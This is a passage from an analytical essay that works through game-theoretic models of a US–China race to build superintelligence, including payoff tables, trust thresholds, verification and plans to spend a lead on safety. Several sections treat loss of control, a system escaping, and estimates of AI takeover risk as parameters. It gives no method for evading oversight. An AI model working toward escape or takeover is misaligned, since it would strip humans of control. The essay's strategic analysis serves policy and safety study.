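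The first consequence is a risk of war. A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The leader might avoid an attack in three ways. The rival might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The leader might keep the project secret, which is hard when it needs so much electricity and construction. Or the rival might think it could still win, but this requires a close race, which would leave the leader no spare time for safety. Espionage doesn't help the leader either, because a rival that can steal its work keeps up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

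The second consequence is a greater risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the military assumption makes it more likely and more damaging. To give a state a decisive advantage, a system must be stronger than every army and every other AI system. This probably requires a sudden jump in capabilities, which would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control. If control failed, the state that built the system would be as helpless as its enemies.

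Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the political system that the race was meant to protect. Whoever controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it is the only one to hold back. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice even if the rival races.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

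The race is an assurance game only if racing alone is worse for a state than mutual restraint. Showing that a race is bad for everyone isn't enough, because that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. The three dangers do apply to a state that races alone, since its rival can still attack it and its system can still escape or fall into the hands of a few people. But Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want survival rather than dominance, so a decisive advantage adds little to a secure peace. Yet they quote Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which goes well beyond survival. If a government values such superiority highly enough, racing alone could be its best outcome, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

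Even a state that wants only to survive may race if it doesn't trust its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China wouldn't build. If it put its own chance of losing control at 40%, that threshold would fall to 60%, so a state that fears the technology more can hold back with less trust in its rival.

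### Three versions of an arms race

Grace had made a similar case in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), using a game whose payoffs change as the danger grows. Building subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other player has, worth 10. In the dangerous versions, both players may also lose everything if anyone builds. Each column below gives one player's expected payoffs at a different chance of disaster.

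| | 0% (arms race) | 50% | 100% (suicide race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only its rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With no risk of disaster, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 50% risk, each player does best by copying the other. At 100%, nobody should build, because a rival's decision to build a disastrous AI is no reason to spend money building another. Once the risk reaches 45%, a player has no incentive to build if the rival doesn't, and above 90% it is better not to build even if the rival does. Grace stresses that she made up the parameters. In reality, extinction is far more than ten times as bad as the cost of developing AI.

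### The disaster probability at which the game changes

Papenhausen replaces Grace's numbers with variables, which makes it possible to calculate the point where the game changes. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe system, *D* the cost of disaster and *p* the probability of disaster if anyone builds. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds alone gets *W* if its system is safe and loses *D* if it isn't, which is worth

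(1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D*

An assurance game requires this to be less than 0, the value of mutual restraint. The two are equal when *p* × *D* = (1 − *p*) × *W*, or

*p* = *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this probability and an assurance game above it. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50%, roughly where Ash put it. The crossover falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

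Papenhausen considers a ratio of nine conservative, because disaster means permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. He notes that Amodei and Musk have each put the probability of disaster at 10% or more, while Altman has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called it probably non-negligible. He concludes that, by their own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms.

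That is true, but "possible" can be a very weak word here. At the crossover itself, a side would have to be certain that its rival was holding back. If losing to a rival's safe system is as bad as winning is good, the trust required is

(1 − *p*) × *W* ÷ (*p* × *D*)

The table gives this figure for different values of *p*. "None" means the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so no amount of trust is enough.

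| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = *W* | None | None | None | 100% |
| *D* = 9*W* | None | 100% | 44% | 11% |
| *D* = 99*W* | 19% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

A leader who believes in a 10% risk and a ratio of nine can therefore keep an agreement only if certain that the rival will comply. At 20%, the same leader could keep it even while thinking the rival more likely to cheat than comply. Moderate changes in how dangerous people think AI is can greatly change how good verification has to be.

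Papenhausen points out that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. A side deciding whether to break an agreement compares restraint with a risky victory, and losing isn't one of those outcomes. So Ash's fear of losing never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the trust required. If *p* is 20% and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, making losing three times as bad raises the trust required from 44% to 62%. The crossover doesn't depend on who is ahead either, though the lead does matter in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a side that pauses can still win.

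### Should a developer race if its rival does?

In Papenhausen's model, the answer is yes at any probability of disaster below 100%. Suppose that the rival is building and that losing is as bad as winning is good. A side that stays out gets −(1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D*, since it either loses to a safe system or suffers the disaster. If it builds too, it has an equal chance of winning or losing when the winner's system is safe, so those two outcomes cancel and leave −*p* × *D*. By joining in, it gains

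(1 − *p*) × *W*

This is positive even if *p* is 99%. The rival's decision has already exposed everyone to the full risk, so a second developer affects only who wins if things go well. *Against Racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does.

This result depends on Papenhausen's assumption that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When readers questioned the model, he replied that it would change if a loser's unsafe system could also cause one, and that with enough risk nobody would want to build, even if a rival was building.

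How much the loser's system matters is easy to work out. Suppose that when the winner's system is safe, the loser's has a chance of *r* × *p* of causing a disaster anyway. Entering the race then adds that extra danger in exactly the cases where there is something to win. It is better to stay out if

*r* × *p* × *D* > *W*

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and *r* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 10% and an assurance game when *p* is between 10% and 11%. Above 11%, each side should hold back whatever the other does. If *r* is one half, the upper limit of the assurance game is 22%.

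A high value of *r* requires the two systems to fail independently. If alignment is so hard that both developers would make the same mistake, the loser's system is dangerous mostly when the winner's is too, so it adds little to the total risk. But a close race may also add danger by leading the winner to cut safety work. In the same example, where the risk is 20% when only one side builds, staying out becomes better if a second builder would raise it above about 29%.

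A developer may also do better by working on safety than by racing. In a more detailed model from AI Impacts, players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and half of each player's safety work also benefits the other. In one of Grace's examples, an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival does no safety work and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. A player's best choice is still to put all its effort into safety, even though it gives up a 50% chance of winning, because this brings the careless rival halfway to full safety. Grace doesn't have much faith in the model. Its main assumption, that safety work helps rivals, is also doubtful, because a rival in a hurry may ignore that work, especially if using it would slow the rival down.

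### Whose payoffs and whose probabilities?

The models treat each country as one person with one set of preferences. In the comments on Papenhausen's post, a reader objected that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. If a disaster is nine times as bad as a win is good for the average citizen, but only twice as bad for the leader, the citizen gains from breaking an agreement only if the risk of disaster is below 10%, and the leader if it is below 33%. At a 20% risk, the leader would want to break an agreement that the citizen would want to keep. Papenhausen said that company leaders might think about life extension in this context, but he doubted that government leaders do. The reader answered that they will start to at about the same time as they start to take extinction seriously.

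Companies have private reasons to race as well. In her 2023 Time article *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Grace remarks that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune care a lot. So companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma even if their governments are not. A dilemma between companies is easier to fix than one between states, because a government can punish its own companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidating firms, regulating their resources and giving them ways to commit themselves can all help in some circumstances.

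Another objection is that the two sides may disagree about the risk. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the United States puts the probability of disaster at 20% while China puts it at 5%, China prefers to build whatever the United States does. The United States would keep an agreement that it trusted, but it can predict that China would break this one, so both build. One side with prisoner's dilemma preferences is enough to ruin an agreement, and better inspection would only confirm what the United States already expected. The United States would have to convince China of the danger, offer it rewards or threaten it with penalties. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise common knowledge of the risks. Papenhausen notes that President Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but finds it hard to say what that means.

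Each side may also believe that it is the careful one. In her article for Time, Grace describes a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might go for it anyway. In Papenhausen's model, both sides have a reason to break an agreement if each puts the risk from its own system at 5% and the risk from the other's at 30%, and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each thinks a race would be very dangerous. A developer's temptation to break the agreement depends on the risk it assigns to its own system, which is where it is most likely to be overconfident.

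Another objection in the comments is that winning may be better than disaster is bad, because disaster only kills everyone alive, while a winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own values. If winning is three times as good as disaster is bad, the crossover rises to 75%. The same commenter replied that real decision-makers don't do utilitarian sums of this kind. Such a vast future is also a reason to care less about who wins, provided that most people in charge of a superintelligence would eventually do something good with it. However, if losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides may prefer a race to a pause when the risk is very low, and so want no agreement. If winning is worth 1, losing −0.5 and disaster −9, this happens when the probability of disaster is below 2.7%.

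A better reply to the argument about the vast future is that a pause doesn't have to give that future up. Papenhausen counts mutual restraint as 0 because nothing happens, but developers who wait could build a safe system later. If mutual restraint is worth *V*, the crossover becomes (*W* − *V*) ÷ (*W* + *D*). With *D* equal to 9*W*, it falls from 10% to 5% if *V* is half of *W*, and rises to 15% if *V* is minus half of *W*, as it might be for someone who thinks mainly of the people who will die waiting for new medicines. So a long pause that nobody expects to lead to a safe system is harder to agree on than one that gives time for research.

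### What would inspectors have to find?

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because cooperation requires less trust as the danger rises. To explain why states sign so few arms-control treaties, they cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who blame a tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to help an attacker. The tradeoff is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and that are used throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

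Katzke and Futerman don't expect arms control to succeed for AI in general, because AI fits that description badly. They think superintelligence is different, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which other countries can see under construction, and no country's economy would depend on a system that didn't exist yet. States could also keep their training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn fewer secrets.

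This is the weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's case. Companies are trying to build superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models they already sell, so there may be no clear point where an ordinary product becomes a forbidden project. A government could also hide a data centre in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

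Ash is wrong that restraint always needs a risk above 50%, but his point about retaliation matters here. A country can still respond after a nuclear strike, but it may not be able to if it discovers that a rival has already built a superintelligence. Inspectors would have to detect a violation early enough for the other side to resume its own work or stop the project by force. Katzke and Futerman hope that the fear of war would be enough to enforce a treaty, without the explicit threat to bomb illegal data centres that Yudkowsky called for in 2023. But a government that expects to finish in secret has little reason to fear war or bombing.

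## How do the size of the lead and the cost of disaster act together?

In Papenhausen's game, the probability at which an agreement becomes possible doesn't depend on who is ahead, because a side that builds alone is certain to win. In the race-to-the-precipice model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, but the model doesn't include a choice between racing and pausing. Roussel and colleagues bring the two together by asking what each of two states would do at every combination of lead and cost of disaster.

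Each state chooses once, to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its safety level is 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. Only the winner's safety level counts. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence.

Racing also makes a state faster. As in the 2013 model, precautions subtract from capability, so reducing them from 1 to 0.85 adds 0.15 to a state's score. The lead, Δ, is measured in the same units. If pausing delays a state by six months compared with racing, then 0.15 represents six months and a lead of 0.2 represents eight.

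A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. Both states get −*C* in a disaster, where *C* can be any size. For example, at *W* = 1 and *C* = 3, a state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if its rival wins safely, and −3 in a disaster.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ ÷ σ))

If only one of them races, its score rises by 0.15 relative to the other's. This is Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula with σ equal to one divided by decisiveness. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But one state always wins in their formulas, so σ really measures how much luck there is in who wins. At σ = 0.1 the leader's chances are as follows:

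| | Lead of 0 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both make the same choice | 50% | 88% |
| Only the leader races | 82% | 97% |
| Only the laggard races | 18% | 62% |

### Two rivals at parity

Suppose that *W* is 1, the states are level and the rival is pausing. Racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, so it owes 39% of its wins to cutting safety. Each of those extra wins is worth *W* more than losing. But every win, including the ones it would have had anyway, now carries a 15% risk of exchanging a payoff of 1 for a payoff of −*C*. Racing and pausing are equally good when

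0.39 × *W* = 0.15 × (1 + *C*)

which gives a *C* of about 1.6. Above that, a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too.

If the rival is racing, pausing is much less attractive. It lowers a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The state gives up 32 percentage points of winning chances, and in return only the remaining 18 points become safe, because the rival's wins are as dangerous as ever. The two choices are equally good when

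0.318 × 0.85 × *W* = 0.182 × 0.15 × (1 + *C*)

which gives a *C* of about 8.9. (The 0.85 is there because a racing winner enjoys its victory only 85% of the time.)

Below 1.6, both states race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. At parity, Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states would prefer a mutual pause. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, called Trust. Above 8.9, both pause whatever each expects the other to do, an outcome called Safe Harmony.

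The Trust range is wide, and how sure a state must be of its rival before pausing varies greatly within it. When *C* is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. This threshold falls to 48% when *C* is 3 and 13% when *C* is 6.

In *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel's group discusses the paper and says that a moratorium becomes stable because the expected payoff of racing turns negative. In fact, the moratorium becomes stable before that happens. At a *C* of 1.6, racing against a pausing rival is still worth 0.5, but this is no better than a mutual pause. That payoff doesn't turn negative until *C* is about 5.7.

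### What a lead does to each side

Suppose one state has a lead of 0.2. If both pause, the leader wins 88% of the time, and racing would raise this only to 97%. Just 9% of its wins would then come from cutting safety, which isn't worth a 15% risk even if *C* is 0. So the leader always pauses if it expects the laggard to pause. If the laggard races, a leader that pauses still wins 62% of the time, and it prefers this to racing once *C* passes about 1.4.

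The laggard, by contrast, raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a pausing leader, so more than two thirds of its wins would come from cutting safety. It keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6.

When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. At a *C* of 2, for example, if the laggard races, the leader gets 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing. If the leader pauses, the laggard gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, so neither gains by switching. The risk of disaster is 5.7%, compared with 15% if both raced, because disaster now happens only if the laggard wins. However, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%.

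The general formulas make it easy to repeat the exercise for other leads. A state pauses in response to a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × *R* − 1

and in response to a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* ÷ 0.15) × (exp(0.15 ÷ σ) − 1) × *R* − 1

where *R* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Applying both conditions to both states gives four thresholds. The only difference between the leader's thresholds and the laggard's is *R*, which falls for the leader and rises for the laggard as the lead grows. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the outcomes are:

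| Lead | Both race (Preemption) | Assurance game (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | *C* below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

A lead therefore makes the leader more willing to stop and the laggard less willing. At a lead of 0.3, the leader would pause even if disaster were no worse than losing. The laggard would still race at a *C* of 3.5, although at parity a *C* less than half as large would have been enough for it to keep an agreement it trusted. People who argue that a large lead makes restraint feasible are right about the leader, but an agreement also requires the laggard's consent.

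The Trust range disappears at a lead of about 0.13, just below the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. A leader that far ahead can pause and stay roughly level with a racing laggard, so it no longer has to match the laggard's choice, and its own trust stops mattering. If a pause sets a state back six months, this lead is a little over five months.

This bears on the earlier disagreement about whether talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead or when the two are level. In the model, parity allows an agreement at the lowest cost of disaster, a *C* of 1.6, but the agreement depends on trust until *C* reaches 8.9. With a lead of 0.13, an agreement requires a *C* of about 3.1, but both sides then pause without needing any trust. A longer lead makes agreement harder, because the laggard's threshold keeps rising, towards 4.2. If both governments think disaster is about twice as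 bad as winning is good, they should therefore want to negotiate at parity and inspect each other very closely, but if they think it is four times as bad, a short lead is better than parity.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also finds that a leader's advantage can make an agreement both safer and harder to sustain, using a quite different model in which the danger is that one side secretly breaks a pause. In the paper's main example, a follower that is six months behind and relies heavily on the leader's ideas needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, which leaves time to discover the breach and respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. But an advantage for the leader also gives the follower less reason to comply. If each side would get half the control in an open race, the agreement can last until month 18.9 of the pause. If the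 leader would get 60%, the agreement can last only until month 2.9.

### How seriously should one take the reckless laggard?

The laggard's thresholds show whether it races, but not how much it gains by racing. At a lead of 0.5, it has a 0.7% chance of winning if both sides pause and a 2.9% chance if it races alone. The formula implies that it should race whenever *C* is below about 4.1, but when *C* is 2, it gains less than 0.01 by racing, or 1% of the value of a safe win, and the resulting chance of disaster is only 0.4%. Roussel and colleagues don't subtract anything from a state's payoff for racing. If they subtracted even 0.02, this laggard would never race. At a lead of 0.2 and the same *C*, the laggard gains 0.09 by racing, so it would still race.

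The Subversion outcome is therefore most believable for a laggard that is a moderate distance behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports this with a model in which a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from human volunteers, who were drawn to unsafe choices when these offered a way to recover from a disadvantage.

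A laggard may also not care much about winning. A commenter on the *Selfish Moratorium* essay objected that China mainly wants to spread cheap models through its economy, and that the race to superintelligence is mostly an American idea. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *W*. If only the laggard's *W* fell to 0.3, at a lead of 0.2 it would pause alongside a pausing leader once *C* passed 0.4, rather than 3.6. The Subversion range would then vanish, because the laggard would also pause at any *C* where the leader was willing to.

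### How luck and the winner's advantage move the boundaries

Lowering *W* makes pausing easier everywhere on the map. Raising σ usually does too, but not for a leader that is far ahead, because it makes that leader's victory less certain. At a lead of 0.3, a leader facing a racing laggard would always pause if σ were 0.1, but at σ = 0.2 it would race if *C* were below about 0.15. The table shows the thresholds for the three combinations that Roussel and colleagues plot.

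| *W* | σ | Parity: a mutual pause is stable above | Parity: both pause whatever they expect above | Lead of 0.2: leader pauses whatever it expects above | Lead of 0.2: both pause above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Every threshold has the form 1 + *C* = *W* × (a factor that depends on the lead, σ and the safety level), so a 30% cut in *W* lowers the threshold value of 1 + *C* by 30%. *W* and *C* therefore affect the result only through the ratio *W* ÷ (1 + *C*), which is enmity once the payoffs are rescaled so that disaster is worth 0. At *W* = 1 and *C* = 3, enmity is 0.25.

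Roussel and colleagues present the idea that disaster can be worse than losing as an advance on the 2013 model. But that model, by Armstrong and colleagues, already allowed this whenever enmity was below 1, so only the choice between racing and pausing is new. *C* is still useful notation because it shows that a government can hate the prospect of losing, with *W* at its maximum, yet have low enmity if it fears disaster far more.

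Luck makes the extra speed less valuable. At parity and σ = 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. At σ = 0.2 it wins only 68% of the time, while running the same 15% risk. Luck has its largest effect on the upper boundary of the Trust range, which falls from 8.9 to 2.2. A state can be better off pausing even if its rival races, because at σ = 0.2 it still has a 32% chance of winning. Without luck, a state at exact parity that pauses while its rival races is certain to lose, so a mutual race remains an equilibrium however bad disaster is.

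### The result as a probability

Most people who discuss the race estimate the probability of disaster rather than *C*. For a fixed *C*, the result can be restated as the minimum probability of disaster from racing at which a mutual pause is stable. At parity, with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and disaster as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 1), that minimum is about 22%.

Papenhausen's game gives 50% for the same comparison. Most of the difference comes from the value of mutual restraint, which is 0 in his game but 0.5 here because each state has an even chance of a safe win. Using 0.5 in his formula lowers his 50% to 25%. The rest arises because a state that races alone at a 22% risk wins about 90% of the time here, rather than always.

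The risk needed to make a mutual pause stable falls quickly as the cost of disaster, *C*, rises. It is about 11% when *C* is 2 and 5% when *C* is 3. Once *C* reaches 4, a mutual pause is stable at any level of risk, however small.

In that last result, even a tiny risk is enough to stop a race because a state that accepts it gains only a tiny amount of speed. At the opposite extreme, when *C* is 1, a state whose rival is racing should race too, even if racing carries a 99% risk, because accepting that much risk gives it an enormous amount of speed.

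### One number for risk and speed

These oddities come from the model's main weakness, which is that the safety level of 0.85 sets both the risk a racing state accepts (15%) and the speed it gains (0.15). So alignment difficulty can't vary on its own, although the choice between racing and pausing depends heavily on it.

Harder alignment could mean either that a system built in a hurry is more dangerous or that a pause has to last longer before the system is safe. Separating the risk from the speed in the formulas shows that these two meanings have opposite effects. The thresholds below are for parity, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

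| Risk when racing | Speed gained by racing | A mutual pause is stable above | Both pause whatever they expect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.15 | *C* = 0.3 | *C* = 3.1 |
| 15% | 0.30 | *C* = 2.2 | *C* = 53 |
| 30% | 0.30 | *C* = 0.6 | *C* = 21 |

If hurried systems become twice as dangerous, pausing gets much easier. If safety work takes twice as long, pausing gets harder, and a state that pauses while its rival races has almost no chance of winning. Changing the safety level to 0.7, as in the last row, does both at once. A mutual pause is then stable at a lower *C* than in the original model, but it takes a far higher *C* to make a state pause without trust. So whether hard alignment makes cooperation rational depends on the kind of difficulty.

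Another assumption of the model is that pausing removes the risk entirely. If a pause only lowers the risk from 15% to 10%, and racing still gains 0.15 in speed, a mutual pause at parity is stable only when *C* is above about 6, instead of 1.6. A government that doubts its scientists would use the time well therefore has a legitimate reason to keep racing. That reason disappears if alignment is extremely hard. If racing carries a 95% risk and pausing a 90% risk, pausing is better at any *C*, because the victories a state gained by racing would almost always end in disaster.

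### Cheating a little

Roussel and colleagues allow only two choices because, in their view, governments decide between policies rather than fine-tuning a safety level. This restriction makes a mutual pause look more stable than it is. At parity with *C* = 2, a state that drops to a safety level of 0.85 while its rival pauses gets 0.45, less than the 0.5 it gets from a mutual pause. But if it drops only to 0.95, it wins 62% of the time with a 5% risk and gets 0.53, more than it gets from a mutual pause.

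If states can reduce their precautions by any amount, a complete mutual pause at parity is stable only when *C* is at least 4. This matches Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which equal rivals with a decisiveness of 10 choose complete safety only if enmity is 0.2 or less. When *C* is between 1.6 and 4, the violations that tempt a state are small ones, which are the hardest for inspectors to find.

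Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option to their model, in which a state continues development but does more safety work. They expect this option to be rational in a narrow range of circumstances. Adding it would bring the model closer to the pacing that Amodei proposes. They also conjecture that states would be more willing to pause if they knew less about each other's position. Relying on this would be unsafe, because Emery-Xu and colleagues found that hidden capabilities can make a race more dangerous when luck plays a large part.

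The model's creators acknowledge other limits. It has only two states and a single round. In a longer contest, they expect that a state would pause only until it could gain more by getting ahead of its rival than by doing further safety work. The model also assumes that both states put the same value on *C* and that each acts as a single decision-maker. The race ends when one state wins, so the model leaves out any disaster the loser's unsafe system might cause later.

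### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. They cite *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), in which 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also cite Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports a 31% chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. They conclude that 15% is an evidence-based estimate of the tail risk.

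The conclusion doesn't follow from those figures, because the share of researchers who give at least 10% is not a probability of disaster, and an outcome can be bad without being a catastrophe. The mean answers to the survey's three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment are better support. They ranged from 14% to 19%, though the medians were only 5% or 10%. None of the questions asked about the extra risk from racing compared with pausing, which is the quantity the model uses.

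An agreement is much harder to sustain when racing carries a lower risk. If racing carries a 5% risk and still gains 0.15 in speed, a mutual pause at parity is stable only when *C* is above about 6.8.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and with it the chance of a stable moratorium. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern had spread, but much of it is about how likely or worrying people think a disaster is, while *C* measures how bad one would be. Their main survey also contains some evidence against a rise, since the average probability that researchers gave to extremely bad long-run outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Answers to the questions specifically about extinction barely changed.

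The *Selfish Moratorium* essay does not predict a pause. It infers from current investment and rhetoric that the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. But two evenly matched rivals with a *C* as high as 5 would also race if neither trusted the other.

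## Can a leader race ahead and then spend its lead on safety?

A state that doesn't trust its rival can try to get so far ahead that it doesn't need to. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with a long enough lead prefers to pause even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway. Some people who take the danger of AI seriously therefore want to race first, then slow down and finish the safety work before anyone else can build a dangerous system.

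### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects governments to break any treaty on superintelligence, made the case for building a lead and then using it for safety in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. In his view, developers would face new safety problems during this period and might have to slow down at critical moments. For example, they might take an extra six months to get more assurance on safety, or move much of their computing power from capabilities to alignment research.

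Aschenbrenner calls two years a healthy lead. He thinks that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion without slowing down. He writes of "cashing in" parts of the lead but doesn't say how large they could be. The six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead.

He would use the remaining months to gain military advantage and negotiate with China. He believes a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would give the United States military dominance even over a nuclear power. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer not to interfere with China and to share the peaceful benefits if China agreed to rules on safety and nonproliferation. He thinks China would accept because it would know that it couldn't win.

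According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, those projects could pull ahead, and he shares his company's fears about Chinese safety standards and military power.

Amodei would like an extra year or two for alignment work, which matches the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants to lock in. But if the lead is only 4 to 8 months, as the AI Futures Project roughly estimates, democracies could not slow down by a year or two on their own without exceeding Amodei's limit. They would first have to reach an agreement with China or lengthen their lead, which Amodei hopes to do by restricting China's access to chips.

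Both plans rely on the same months of lead for safety work and for an advantage over the rival. A leader that spends its whole lead on safety ends up level with its rival, with no military advantage and nothing to bargain with. To keep a 12-month lead, the United States could spend 12 months on safety if it started 24 months ahead, but none if it started nine months ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough for dominance if the intelligence explosion is fast. The United States could then spend more of its lead on safety, but China would be more afraid of being a few months behind.

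### When do extra months change the outcome?

An invented example shows how the plan is supposed to work. Suppose someone holds these beliefs about how much extra time a powerful AI system will need before it is safe to run:

| Extra time needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 6 months | 25% |
| 3 years | 20% |
| 10 years | 15% |

If the leader spends its entire lead on safety work, a three-month lead is enough in 40% of cases, the same as no lead. A nine-month or 24-month lead is enough in 65%. A three-year slowdown, which would need an agreement, is enough in 85%.

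A lead changes the outcome only when the safety work takes extra time but no longer than the lead. The nine-month lead makes a difference in 25% of cases. In 40%, the system would have been safe without it, and in the other 35%, the lead runs out before the work is finished. Confident optimists should therefore see little safety value in a lead because they think it is unnecessary, and confident pessimists because they think it is far too short. The plan appeals most to people who think alignment needs months of extra work.

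The example assumes that unfinished safety work is useless. If half the work removed half the risk, as in the race-to-the-precipice model, short leads would look better:

| Extra time available | Chance of a safe system if only finished work counts | Chance if partial work counts in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 3 months | 40% | 55% |
| 9 months | 65% | 71% |
| 24 months | 65% | 81% |
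| 3 years | 85% | 90% |

Extending a lead from 9 to 24 months improves the outcome by ten percentage points in the last column but not at all in the middle one. People who agree about how long alignment will take can therefore disagree about whether to pursue a longer lead.

### Estimates of the risk

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published estimates of this kind in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). His rough figures for the chance of an AI takeover are:

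| Situation | Time for safety work | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company won't spend much of its lead | Little | 45% |
| The leading company spends much of its lead | A lead of 2 to 9 months | 20% |
| The US government makes lead time a top priority | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| A strong international agreement allows a slowdown | About 10 years | 7% |

The largest drop, 25 percentage points, comes from the leading company's willingness to use a lead of a few months for safety. Lengthening the lead from months to years brings a further drop of only 7 points. On these numbers, whether the leader uses its lead this way matters more than whether the lead lasts months or years.

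These figures are one person's judgements, and the situations they describe differ in more than lead time. A government that makes lead time a priority would probably also protect the companies from spies, and a company that spends its lead on safety is likely to be more careful in other ways. The figures therefore can't isolate the value of an extra month.

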